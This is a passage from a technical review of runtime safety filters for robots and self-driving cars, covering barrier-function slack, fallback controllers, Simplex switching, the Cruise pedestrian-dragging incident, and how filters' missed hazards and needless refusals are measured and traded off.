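Chang and colleagues built a monitor that acts on such records. Their simulated car has a filter with quadratic slack. The monitor marks a step as bad unless the chosen action exceeds the barrier condition by at least 1, and it tolerates one bad step in any five. Their proof also requires the slack to be capped, at 3.8 with these settings. The four good steps each gain at least 1, so together they can offset one step that falls short by 3.8. The cap is slightly below 4 because earlier gains fade. A window of five steps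 that begins in a safe state therefore also ends in one.

Once the car has used up its allowance of bad steps, a more cautious filter can take over. In 300 simulated runs, with pedestrians' positions uncertain by up to 5 metres, the car avoided collisions in 67% of runs with the relaxed filter alone and in 94% to 96% with the monitor. Using a cautious filter throughout achieved 97% to 98%, but the car's minimum distance from pedestrians averaged 11 to 12 metres, compared with 7 to 8 metres with the monitor. The relaxed filter also ignored the uncertainty about the pedestrians, which the cautious ones took into account, so the comparison does not show how much counting bad steps contributed. Chang and colleagues add that switching filters cannot restore safety once no available action leads back to it.

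### Actuation authority

Slack is more likely when the actuators have little influence on the barrier. Kushwaha and Biron use an authority ratio to check for this before training. They multiply each actuator's effect on the barrier by half the actuator's range, add the results, and divide the sum by the margin. For the two thrusters, the sum is 2, so a margin of 0.5 gives a ratio of 4. They take the median ratio over the states in the calibration data and treat a median below 2 as a warning.

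They tried the ratio on the two navigation tasks from earlier. In Point Circle 2, the robot circles inside a square. In Point Run 0, it runs along a corridor and has to turn before it can push away from a wall. They trained policies for each task with two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO.

| | Point Circle 2 | Point Run 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median authority ratio | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Steps with slack, SAC policies | 0.3% | 10.6% |
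| Unsafe episodes, SAC policies | 0% | 26% |
| Steps with slack, PPO policies | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe episodes, PPO policies | 0% | 10% |

When the robot faces straight along the corridor, pushing does not change its sideways speed, and turning changes only its heading during the next step. Both entries of a are then close to zero, and so is M. A one-step filter therefore has no useful action available and uses slack. A larger margin did not help, because it raised the requirement without giving the robot more influence. None of the SAC policies passed the safety test at any margin up to eight times the calibrated one.

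The ratio was below 2 on both tasks, so it gave a false warning for Circle 2. It ranked the two tasks correctly, but that is only one comparison. The ratio can't predict failure partly because it compares the actuators' influence with the margin alone. The full requirement b also depends on how close the machine is to the limit and how fast it is approaching, and both depend on the policy. The median can also hide a few states with almost no authority.

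Authority can also shrink after the designer has measured it. Kushwaha and Biron's simulated quadrotors can vary their thrust by only 10% around the value for hovering, and 5% more mass uses up half of that reserve. At full thrust, a drone of the original mass can slow its descent by 0.98 metres per second squared, but the heavier one can slow by only 0.47. The heavier drone therefore needs 27 centimetres to stop from a descent of 0.5 metres per second, instead of 13.

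The heavier three-dimensional drone broke its altitude limit in every episode. It still did so when the filter used the simulator's physical model, so errors in the learned model were not the cause. However, the physical model contained the drone's original mass, so this filter also overestimated how quickly the drone could stop falling. The test does not show that a filter with the correct mass would fail.

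The heavier drone's motors were often strong enough to stop it if the filter intervened earlier. Kushwaha and Biron also selected margins by testing the drones under a mixture of disturbances, and most of these were two to eight times the calibrated margin. With the selected margins, 0% to 16% of the heavier drone's episodes were unsafe. A larger margin helped the drone because it made the filter intervene earlier, but the robot in the corridor needed a different sequence of actions.

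### Minimising the violation first

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of relaxing conflicting constraints on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their relaxed safe set algorithm solves a single optimization problem, minimizing the squared distance from the proposed action plus a weighted sum of squared slacks, so it trades safety against the task.

Their projected safe set algorithm works in two stages. The first ignores the task and finds the smallest slacks, measured by the sum of their squares, that leave at least one action available. The second keeps those slacks fixed and finds the available action nearest to the policy's proposal. In the example where the policy proposes 0 and safety requires 1, the first stage finds that no slack is needed, and the second returns exactly 1. The designer doesn't have to choose how to weight safety against the task.

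In eight simulated tasks, the robot had to move its wrists to a series of targets among 5 to 50 spheres, some of them moving. With its weight set to 10, the single-stage algorithm often tracked the targets better than the two-stage algorithm but violated the constraints more. The team then tried 54 weights on each task. Low weights improved tracking but allowed large violations. On some tasks, raising an already high weight made tracking worse without reducing violations further. The best weight differed between tasks, whereas the two-stage algorithm came close to the best trade-off on all eight without tuning. On a real robot, it also prevented collisions while an operator guided both arms inside a cabinet.

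Minimising violations at the present step does not always get the robot out of a conflict between constraints. For the wrist between two shelves, moving towards neither shelf gives the smallest total violation. Nothing in the first stage directs the arm towards the opening, so the arm leaves only if the task moves it that way. Because the tests used squared slacks, a real conflict can still spread violations over several constraints, as in Morton and colleagues' comparison. Chen and colleagues gave every constraint the same weight and left priorities to future work.

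### Barriers that account for actuator limits

A designer can also try to prevent infeasible problems by choosing a barrier that accounts for the actuators' limits. The cart's formula does this because it includes the braking strength. For machines without such a formula, *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning the barrier from recordings. The method builds on the recursion for the value function V in reachability analysis, where the maximum covers only actions the actuators can produce. An exact solution therefore leaves an acceptable action at every protected state. If the recursion starts from the smallest of several constraint margins, the barrier also accounts for conflicts between the constraints.

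The recordings contain only some of the possible actions. To avoid guessing the results of the others, Tayal and colleagues learn the barrier from the recorded transitions and give extra weight to those with the best outcomes. They use a learned dynamics model only when the filter computes its corrections.

They tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. A policy that imitated the recordings was safe in 49% of episodes. Adding their filter raised this to 98.3%, while filters based on three earlier methods for learning barriers reached between 92.5% and 93.6%. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raised their filter's rate to 99.5%. But when they also used the learned model to train the barrier, only 94.6% of episodes were safe.

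Tayal and colleagues caution that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate. If its errors place an irrecoverable state inside the protected set, the filter can still have no feasible action there, so the designer needs a rule for what the machine does next.

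## Choosing the fallback and checking that it works

A fallback takes over in some of the worst states a machine can be in, close to a hazard and often at speed. It has to bring the machine to a state where it can safely stay, without violating any safety constraint along the way, using only the sensors and actuators that still work. A designer can test this by simulating the fallback before it is needed.

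### The backup-rollout argument

Suppose the fallback is a backup controller that always chooses the same action in the same state. In a simulated run called a rollout, the layer starts from a state x₀ and runs the backup for H steps, reaching states x₁, …, x_H. x₀ passes if no state in the rollout violates a constraint and x_H lies in a resting set, a set of safe states that the backup never leaves once inside. As in model predictive shielding, the layer accepts the policy's action only if the action leads to a state that passes, and otherwise runs the backup.

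*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that one backup step from a passing state always leads to another passing state. If that step takes the machine to x₁, a new rollout from there visits x₂ to x_H, which the layer has already found safe, and one new state, x_H+1. Because x_H is in the resting set and the backup never leaves that set, x_H+1 is in it too. So x₁ passes, and the same reasoning applies to every later backup step.

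In the cart example, the wall is at 1 metre and the brakes decelerate the cart at 1 metre per second squared. The cart is at 0.4 metres, moving at 1 metre per second. The backup is full braking, and the resting set contains every state in which the cart is stopped short of the wall. The rollout takes ten steps of 0.1 seconds and ends with the cart stopped at 0.9 metres, so the state passes. After one real braking step, the cart is at 0.495 metres, moving at 0.9 metres per second. The new rollout consists of the nine remaining steps of the old one and a tenth in which the cart stands still.

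Because the layer tests the state that an action leads to, it has always approved the fallback one step before it might be needed. If the layer rejects the next action or doesn't finish its calculation in time, a tested fallback is ready.

The states that pass are usually only part of the recoverable set, because they depend on one particular backup. Kim and colleagues explain in their review that only the resting set passes if H is zero, and that a longer rollout adds states.

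A calibrated check also needs an argument that the backup works. Calibration can, for example, limit the probability of accepting a hazardous action to 2%. This also limits the probability of leaving the passing states in one step to 2%, but only under the proof's assumption that the backup works after every refusal.

### How the argument breaks

If the model is wrong, the real machine leaves the simulated path. Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by only 0.8 metres per second squared. From 0.4 metres it needs 0.625 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.2 metres per second, although the backup did what the rollout assumed. Randomness causes a similar problem, because a single rollout follows only one possible future. A drone in gusty wind needs rollouts that cover every gust it has to withstand.

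The simulation may also use information that the machine lacks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* used a ball rolling through a maze, with a backup that pushed against the ball's motion until the ball stopped. This backup needs only the ball's velocity. A backup that steered around an obstacle would need the obstacle's position, which two of the three encoders tested mostly failed to preserve. Gao and colleagues warn that shared errors in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

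A backup with internal state can invalidate the safety proof. Suppose it brakes gently for half a second and then hard, and the layer restarts this sequence whenever it rejects an action. If the policy regains control every few steps, the machine may never reach the hard braking included in the rollout. The designer has to include the backup's timer in the state or let the manoeuvre finish before returning control to the policy.

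The rollout has to end in a true resting set. If the cart starts at 0.6 metres and the rollout lasts only five steps, the cart reaches 0.975 metres without a violation, but it is still moving at 0.5 metres per second and will hit the wall. In the maze experiment, the researchers checked 2,500 rollouts of ten braking actions each. The ball always ended at zero speed and touched nothing afterwards. If those rollouts were independent and representative, the failure rate is below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. This check tests the length of the rollout and the resting set, but not the simulator's accuracy.

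Stopping provides a resting set only for machines that can stay put without power. An aeroplane needs airspeed to produce lift, so its backup might be to circle at a fixed altitude, which it can do only until the fuel runs out. A robot balancing on two wheels has to keep driving them under its centre of mass and topples if the motors stop. Even a robot arm bolted to a table may not be safe with its power off. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) simulate arms with disabled joints, where everything beyond such a joint moves freely under gravity.

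### Comparing the options

| Fallback | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Hold still: cancel the commanded motion | A hazard is approaching, or the machine is already too close to one |
| Brake to a stop | The distance is too short, the surface is slippery, or a vehicle is close behind |
| Retreat from the hazard | Something that the retreat rule ignores is in the way |
| Sample other actions until one passes | The check is wrong about the one that passes, or that action keeps the machine near the hazard |
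| Project onto the nearest acceptable action | The correction keeps the machine near the hazard, or no correction exists |
| Run a learned safety policy | The state is unlike the training data, or the policy has no proven resting set |
| Halt and switch off the motors | The machine needs power to balance, fly or hold a load |
| Hand over to a person | The hazard arrives before the person has understood the situation |

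Braking can create a hazard that the original check did not consider. By December 2022, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA had received three reports of rear-end collisions with self-driving cars made by Cruise. In each case, the car had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

Sampling is risky because each action tried is another chance for an imperfect check to accept an unsafe one. Suppose the check accepts 2% of unsafe actions and the layer tries 50 actions, all unsafe. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one action passes. Errors on similar actions are usually correlated, so the real chance may be lower, but it can still be well above 2%.

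Some systems try several fallbacks in order. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the robot first tries a verified braking manoeuvre. If that fails, it reverses to the most recent state that had an acceptable action. The next option is to plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and the last is to ask a person to take over. Reversing assumes that the path behind is still clear, and a shorter horizon can miss a danger beyond it.

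The last resort may be less thoroughly checked than the options before it. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies a recovery manoeuvre before starting it and monitors the scene while the vehicle carries it out. If no manoeuvre passes, the vehicle brakes conservatively, and this braking does not have to pass the same check.

Having more than one backup can also reduce needless interventions. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several backups along with the learned policy itself. If the learned policy's simulated path satisfies the constraints, the filter can leave the policy's action unchanged, even when every prepared backup would be too cautious. But a learned policy has no proven resting set, so its simulation supports a safety claim only for the simulated period.

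### Four fallbacks under one check

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* compares holding, retreating, sampling and projection, using the same check for each. In its simulation, a robot arm carries a conductive object past a battery with two exposed terminals. The object could cause a short circuit if it came close to both at once. The terminals are 50 millimetres apart, at carrying height, between the places where the arm picks up the object and puts it down. OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, controls the arm.

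The check predicts three steps ahead and blocks an action that would bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals. An episode counts as hazardous if the object comes that close anyway. Each row covers 192 episodes with matching starting conditions.

| Fallback | Task completed | Hazardous episodes | Actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
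| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampling | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

When the fallback was to hold still rather than retreat, the arm lost most of its successes and was no safer. The filter also rejected about ten times as many actions, probably because the arm stayed where it was, so the policy received almost the same observation and proposed almost the same movement again.

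Projection and sampling had slightly higher task completion than retreat, but the differences were not statistically significant. The extra hazards with projection and sampling probably come from staying close to the terminals. Under a check that combined two distance rules, hazardous episodes rose from 10.9% to 17.7% when the researchers let a single projected correction use up to 90% of the remaining clearance instead of 50%.

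With a stricter check that kept the object 10 millimetres from each terminal separately, sampling led to hazards in 35.9% of episodes, more than with no filter, although the difference could be due to chance. With retreat, the rate stayed at 1.6%. In a test with a second policy, which carried a bowl, this check with retreat reduced hazardous episodes from 9.4% to 6.2%, while the other three fallbacks left the rate at 9.4%.

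Retreat still depended on accurate measurements. When the filter's estimate of the object's size had a typical error of 10 millimetres, hazardous episodes rose from 1.6% to 12.0% under the stricter check. An underestimate makes the object seem further from both terminals than it is. The experiment measured only the danger at the terminals, so it doesn't show that retreating is safe when a person or another fragile object is behind the arm.

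### Simplex and handing control back

The Simplex architecture is an established way to combine an untrusted, high-performance controller with a simple backup controller trusted to be safe. A monitor decides which of them acts. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running.

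Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as possible. The monitor can test whether the neural network's action leaves enough distance to stop by simulating one step or by computing every state the rover could reach in one step. It can also shrink the region in which braking works by the greatest distance the state could move in one step, and switch to the safe controller when the rover leaves the smaller region.

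In the traditional version, the safe controller keeps control for good after a switch. This avoids repeated switching, but the machine may never finish its task. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the policy's action passes its check, the two controllers may alternate. For example, a policy that keeps accelerating towards a wall will trigger the brakes, regain control when there is a little room and accelerate again. This is safe if all the premises of the rollout argument hold, but it wears out the machine and makes little progress.

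Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning control to the learned policy stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. One version simulates the policy for several steps and returns control only if the policy would not trigger another switch in that time. The other waits until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. Their network also retrains while the safe controller is in control, to make it less likely to repeat the refused action.

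Blending the two controllers gives smoother commands than switching between them, but their commands can cancel. If the policy steers left round a post and the backup steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists this cancellation among the reasons why blended controllers are hard to verify.

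Their own design switches among several safe controllers, so the robot can use whichever recovers best in the current conditions. However, switching quickly between controllers that are each stable can make the whole system unstable. One standard remedy is to require a minimum time between switches. Most of the analysis takes place before the robot runs. On their path-following robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

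### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The most detailed account is a heavily redacted analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines its timelines with those of a law firm's report and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise favourably.

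A human driver in a Nissan struck the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. One twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

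The vehicle had several prepared responses to a collision and chose one based on what it had hit, where and how severely. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the laser sensors supplying the collision detector detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The detector recorded a side impact, for which the prescribed response was to pull over to the outermost lane.

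The vehicle was already in that lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software calculated that the vehicle had further to go. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

A different safeguard ended the drag. The pedestrian's body resisted the vehicle's movement and made one wheel turn differently from the others. The vehicle treated this as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped three seconds later. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

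Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The vehicle responded as its rules prescribed for the collision its software had inferred. In terms of the rollout argument, the manoeuvre depended on the pedestrian's location, which the sensors had not reliably provided.

The industry calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. He argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it knows the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had already started to pull over. Pulling over does have a purpose, because robotaxis stranded in traffic had blocked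 streets and obstructed emergency crews.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software in 950 vehicles and described an update that would have kept the robotaxi stationary. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet has only a 5% to 39% chance of having such a collision in five million miles, roughly the distance Cruise's vehicles had driven by then. A designer therefore can't rely on ordinary driving to test a fallback, and has to create the situations that trigger it.

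A detected collision triggered Cruise's collision response, whereas the safety layers that researchers test check each action a learned policy proposes and trigger a fallback when they refuse one. The accident is therefore evidence about choosing and executing a fallback, but it does not show how often safety filters miss hazards.

### When some harm is unavoidable

Once a machine is outside the recoverable set, the rollout argument no longer applies, but the choice of action still matters. For the cart that started too close to the wall, full braking at the first check would have nearly halved the impact speed. A layer that only labels actions safe or unsafe would label both braking and accelerating unsafe there, so the designer also needs a way to rank unsafe actions.

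Nguyen and colleagues apply this idea earlier, while the robot is planning its path. They assume that a sudden failure, such as a disabled joint, may come without warning, and they define its impact as

impact = probability of a harmful interaction, given a failure × severity

The planner calculates this product for the robot's body, the object it carries and the object's contents, each paired with every nearby thing it could damage. It then adds up the products and balances the total against the cost of the route.

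Suppose a robot carrying hot soup can pass close to a seated person or take a detour that carries an extra penalty of 2 units. If the robot failed, the soup would hit the person with probability 0.3 on the direct route and 0.05 on the detour. With a severity of 10, the impacts (probability times severity) are 3 and 0.5. The detour reduces the impact by 2.5, which outweighs the extra penalty if the planner weights the two equally. For cold water with a severity of 1, the detour reduces the impact by only 0.25, so the robot takes the direct route.

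The formula leaves out how likely the robot is to fail. A robot that fails once a year would therefore take the same detours as one that fails every day, unless the designer changes the weight on impact. Someone also has to decide how severe a scald is compared with a broken vase.

### What a failure looks like in the logs

An engineer who reads only that "the safety layer failed" in an accident report cannot tell what to repair, because the five failures listed in the table need different repairs.

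| Failure | What the machine executes | How it shows in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The policy's action, unchanged | The check accepts the action, and a violation follows with no refusal before it |
| Relaxed constraint | A corrected action that still falls short | The solver reports success, but the slack is positive |
| Failed backup | The backup, with a different result from the rollout | A refusal comes first, then the measured states leave the simulated path or violate a constraint |
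| Repeated switching | The policy and the backup in turn | Control changes hands many times in a short period, and the commands jump |
| Needless stop | The backup, although the policy's action was safe | A refusal with no violation, and a simulation of the refused action stays safe |

An engineer can recognise a failed backup only if the log contains both the rollout that the layer relied on and the states that followed. The engineer has to simulate the refused action from the logged state to identify a needless stop, and the answer is only as reliable as the simulator.

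The log should also record the reason for each fallback. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) did this for a simulated cruise control that kept a distance from the car in front. One version of its filter used the fallback 1,224 times in 90,000 steps. In 812 of those cases no acceptable action existed, and in the other 412 one existed but the solver failed to find it. Full braking was the easiest way to meet every constraint, so the researchers could tell the two kinds of case apart by testing whether full braking would have passed.

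The distance to the car in front was already too short in 439 of the 812 cases, but in none of the 412. Earlier intervention might prevent some of the 812, while the 412 require a better solver. If the log had recorded only "fallback", it would have been impossible to tell the two groups apart.

A filter that stops too often can look excellent if only collisions are counted. In the maze experiment, one filter reduced wall contacts from 37% of episodes to 1%. But in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything before time ran out, which never happened without a filter. Zhong and colleagues therefore report both the robot's collision rate and how often it uses each fallback.

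## Counting false negatives and false positives, and setting the threshold

An assessor needs two rates to judge how well a check separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The false-negative rate is the fraction of the policy's unsafe proposed actions that the check accepts. The false-positive rate is the fraction of the policy's safe proposed actions that the check refuses.

Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 1% are unsafe. The check misses 2% of the unsafe actions and refuses 16.1% of the safe ones. On average, its decisions then look like this:

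| | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 830.6 | 0.2 | 830.8 |
| Refused | 159.4 | 9.8 | 169.2 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The check catches 98% of hazards, but only about 6% of its refusals stop an unsafe action. Someone watching the machine would see about 16 needless refusals for every justified one.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here. This check is right 84% of the time. A check that accepts every action would miss every hazard, yet it would be right 99% of the time because 99% of the actions are safe.

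The share of refusals that are justified also depends on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are unsafe. The 16.1% comes from an experiment described below, in which 16.8% of the recorded actions were unsafe. At that base rate, about 55% of the same filter's refusals would be justified. A test with many unsafe actions therefore makes refusals look much more reliable than they will be in ordinary use, where fewer actions are unsafe.

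### Denominators and labels in published figures

Some papers divide both kinds of error by the total number of cases. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) tests monitors that predict whether a robot will reach a requested goal safely. It reports a false-negative rate of 12.3% for its own monitor on a robot arm. The four figures in each row of the results add up to 100%, so this is a share of all runs. Of all runs, 13.2% would have failed and triggered an alarm, and another 12.3% would have failed without one, so the monitor missed 48% of the failures. In the navigation task, the same conversion changes a rate of 4.4% to 10.5%.

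Both rates also depend on how the researchers decided which actions were unsafe. If a test run ends in a crash, a better controller might still have saved the machine. So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a deterministic system a safe run proves that safety was possible, whereas an unsafe run may only show that the policy was poor. They train a classifier that gives extra weight to the reliable safe labels. (They call a safe case "positive", so their aim of zero false positives means zero false negatives in the terms used here.)

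### Errors that come together

If the check's errors on the ten unsafe actions are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If they are not, the chance can be anywhere from 2% to 20%. It is 2% if the check always catches all ten or misses all ten, which can happen, for example, when all the misses come from one obstacle that the encoder ignores. It is 20% if no run has more than one miss.

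The expected number of misses is 0.2 per run in all these cases, or 20 over a hundred runs. When misses cluster, fewer runs contain any, but in those that do, later checks are unlikely to catch what the first one missed. A check that misses an obstacle on one step will probably miss it on the next, when braking might still have helped.

Refusals can also cluster. If the 169 refusals are spread evenly, the fallback interrupts the policy about every sixth step, but if they come one after another, the machine may work normally for most of the run and then stand still. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so an assessor also needs to know how long the interruptions last and how many tasks the machine finishes.

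### Three filters with the same target for misses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three filters with the same target miss rate, 2% of hazards, so they differ mainly in how many safe actions they refuse. It tests them in the simulated maze described earlier, where a ball brakes whenever the filter refuses an action. Each episode has one block in a random position. The encoders receive two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block.

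The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions, with five pushes per action. They labelled an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while it braked afterwards. An action therefore counts as a hazard even if clever steering, instead of braking, could have avoided the contact.

The filters differ in how the safety labels enter the training of the encoder. The planner latent comes from the world model that the ball's planner uses, which learned to predict the next latent without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same model, trained to predict the safety label as well as the next latent. The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only to predict the label and the time the ball needs to brake. This latent has 20 numbers, compared with 192 for each of the other two.

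If two situations have the same latent and the policy proposes the same action, a filter has to treat them alike, even if only one of them is safe. Recorded latents are almost never identical, so the researchers sorted similar latents into 100 groups and similar actions into nine, and called each pair of latent group and action group a cell. They defined the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

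Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions and 10 hazards, in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is 60%. The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse if it must accept no hazard in the data. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe actions in those cells, which are the ones the overlap counts. If it refuses no other cells, it reaches the minimum. If the filter may miss one hazard in ten, it can accept cell B and refuse only 10% of the safe actions.

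Each filter the researchers ran uses a small neural network, rather than cells, to score an action's risk from the latent and the action. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, taking one hazard from each of 598 episodes and using the eleventh-lowest score, so ten of these hazards would have passed.

| Latent | Overlap | All hazards missed | Hazards caused by the block missed | Safe actions refused |
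|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The filter on the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as either of the other two filters. The difference between the other two is too small to matter, because choosing different calibration hazards changed their refusal rates by several percentage points.

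The overlap is useful for comparing latents, but it doesn't predict a filter's refusal rate. The trained networks refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they can accept one action and refuse another in the same cell, and may miss a few hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent.

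The refusal rate also depends on how well the network learned. The same kind of network refused more safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block (25.9%) than when it received the safety latent. Missing information therefore cannot explain all the differences between the filters.

### Hazards hidden in an average

The filter on the planner latent met its target, missing 1.8% of all hazards, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards that would not have existed without the block. The overall miss rate stayed low because the block caused only a small share of the hazards, at most about 12% given these two rates. A filter can meet a 2% target while missing every hazard of a kind that makes up 2% of the total.

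To test directly whether each filter could detect the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. The ball, its velocity and the proposed action were identical within each pair, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent was right about both scenes in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent in 86%.

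An assessor can find such a group only by reporting misses separately for each kind of hazard, which requires enough examples of each. The conformal method needs at least 49 hazards to set a 2% target, so separate 2% targets for walls and blocks would need 49 of each. A stricter threshold would reduce the misses on the block, but a filter that cannot detect the block would then also refuse many harmless pushes.

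### Choosing a threshold

A single pair of error rates describes a filter at only one setting. A stricter setting can stall the machine, as SQRL's did in the block-lifting task. In the maze, the researchers also measured how many safe actions each filter refused at other targets.

| Target for missed hazards | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
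| 0.5% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 24.7% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The three filters are about equal at a target of 20%, so a comparison at that setting alone would have missed the safety latent's advantage, which grows as the target becomes stricter.

To choose a row, the designer must decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Suppose the filter on the safety latent checks 10 unsafe actions and 990 safe ones, as in the first example. Lowering the target from 20% to 10% avoids one miss and adds 28 needless refusals. Lowering it from 2% to 1% avoids only 0.1 misses and adds 44 needless refusals, or about 440 per avoided miss. At the maze's base rate of 16.8%, that second change would add only about 22 per avoided miss. A threshold that seems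 sensible on data with many hazards may therefore be far too strict for a machine that rarely encounters them.

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter, at the 2% target, in 150 episodes. In the table, the first two columns are shares of the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the last two are shares of all 150. "Stalled" means the ball had neither reached the goal nor touched anything after 60 actions.

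| Filter | Reached the goal | Stalled | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and hit far fewer obstacles. It hit walls more often than with the other two latents, probably in part because a ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something. This filter used a slightly different network from the one in the earlier tables, which refused 19.4% of safe actions. The 2% target doesn't strictly apply to these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and the planner proposes different ones. The experiment also used only one maze and one world model.

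### Finding missed hazards before deployment

The simplest way to reduce misses is to move the threshold. An early study, *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018), measured how much accuracy this loses on simulated systems. It trained networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. Each network gave a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as an alarm. On a model of a nerve cell, lowering this threshold to 0.32 cut misses from 0.10% to 0.05% of all states tested, while accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points. At 0.06, there were no misses in the test, and accuracy fell by 0.37 points. Even with no misses in a test of 10,000 states, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

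Moving the threshold affects every decision. To correct particular mistakes, Phan and colleagues also searched for counterexamples, which are unsafe states that the network classifies as safe. A search program looked for states where the network's score was furthest from the truth, as determined by a simulator or a verification tool. They added the counterexamples to the training data, retrained the network and searched again.

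On three of the four systems Phan and colleagues tried, the search found no more misses after five to ten rounds, and false positives rose slightly. The fourth was a model of a car's powertrain. After 150 rounds, its misses had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15% of all states, but false positives had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%, and the search was still finding about 70 misses per round. They prove that the method eventually eliminates misses with high probability, but the proof assumes that the search always finds a miss if one exists. The search also relies on the simulator to identify unsafe states, so it cannot find hazards that the simulator leaves out.

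A check can also miss hazards because its constraint is wrong, for example after damage has changed how the machine moves. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) trained a second component to recognise unsafe states that the original monitor missed. Adding this component reduced violations by 37% on a simulated pendulum. They did not resolve how to ensure that its estimate covers every unsafe state.

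### Adapting the threshold during operation

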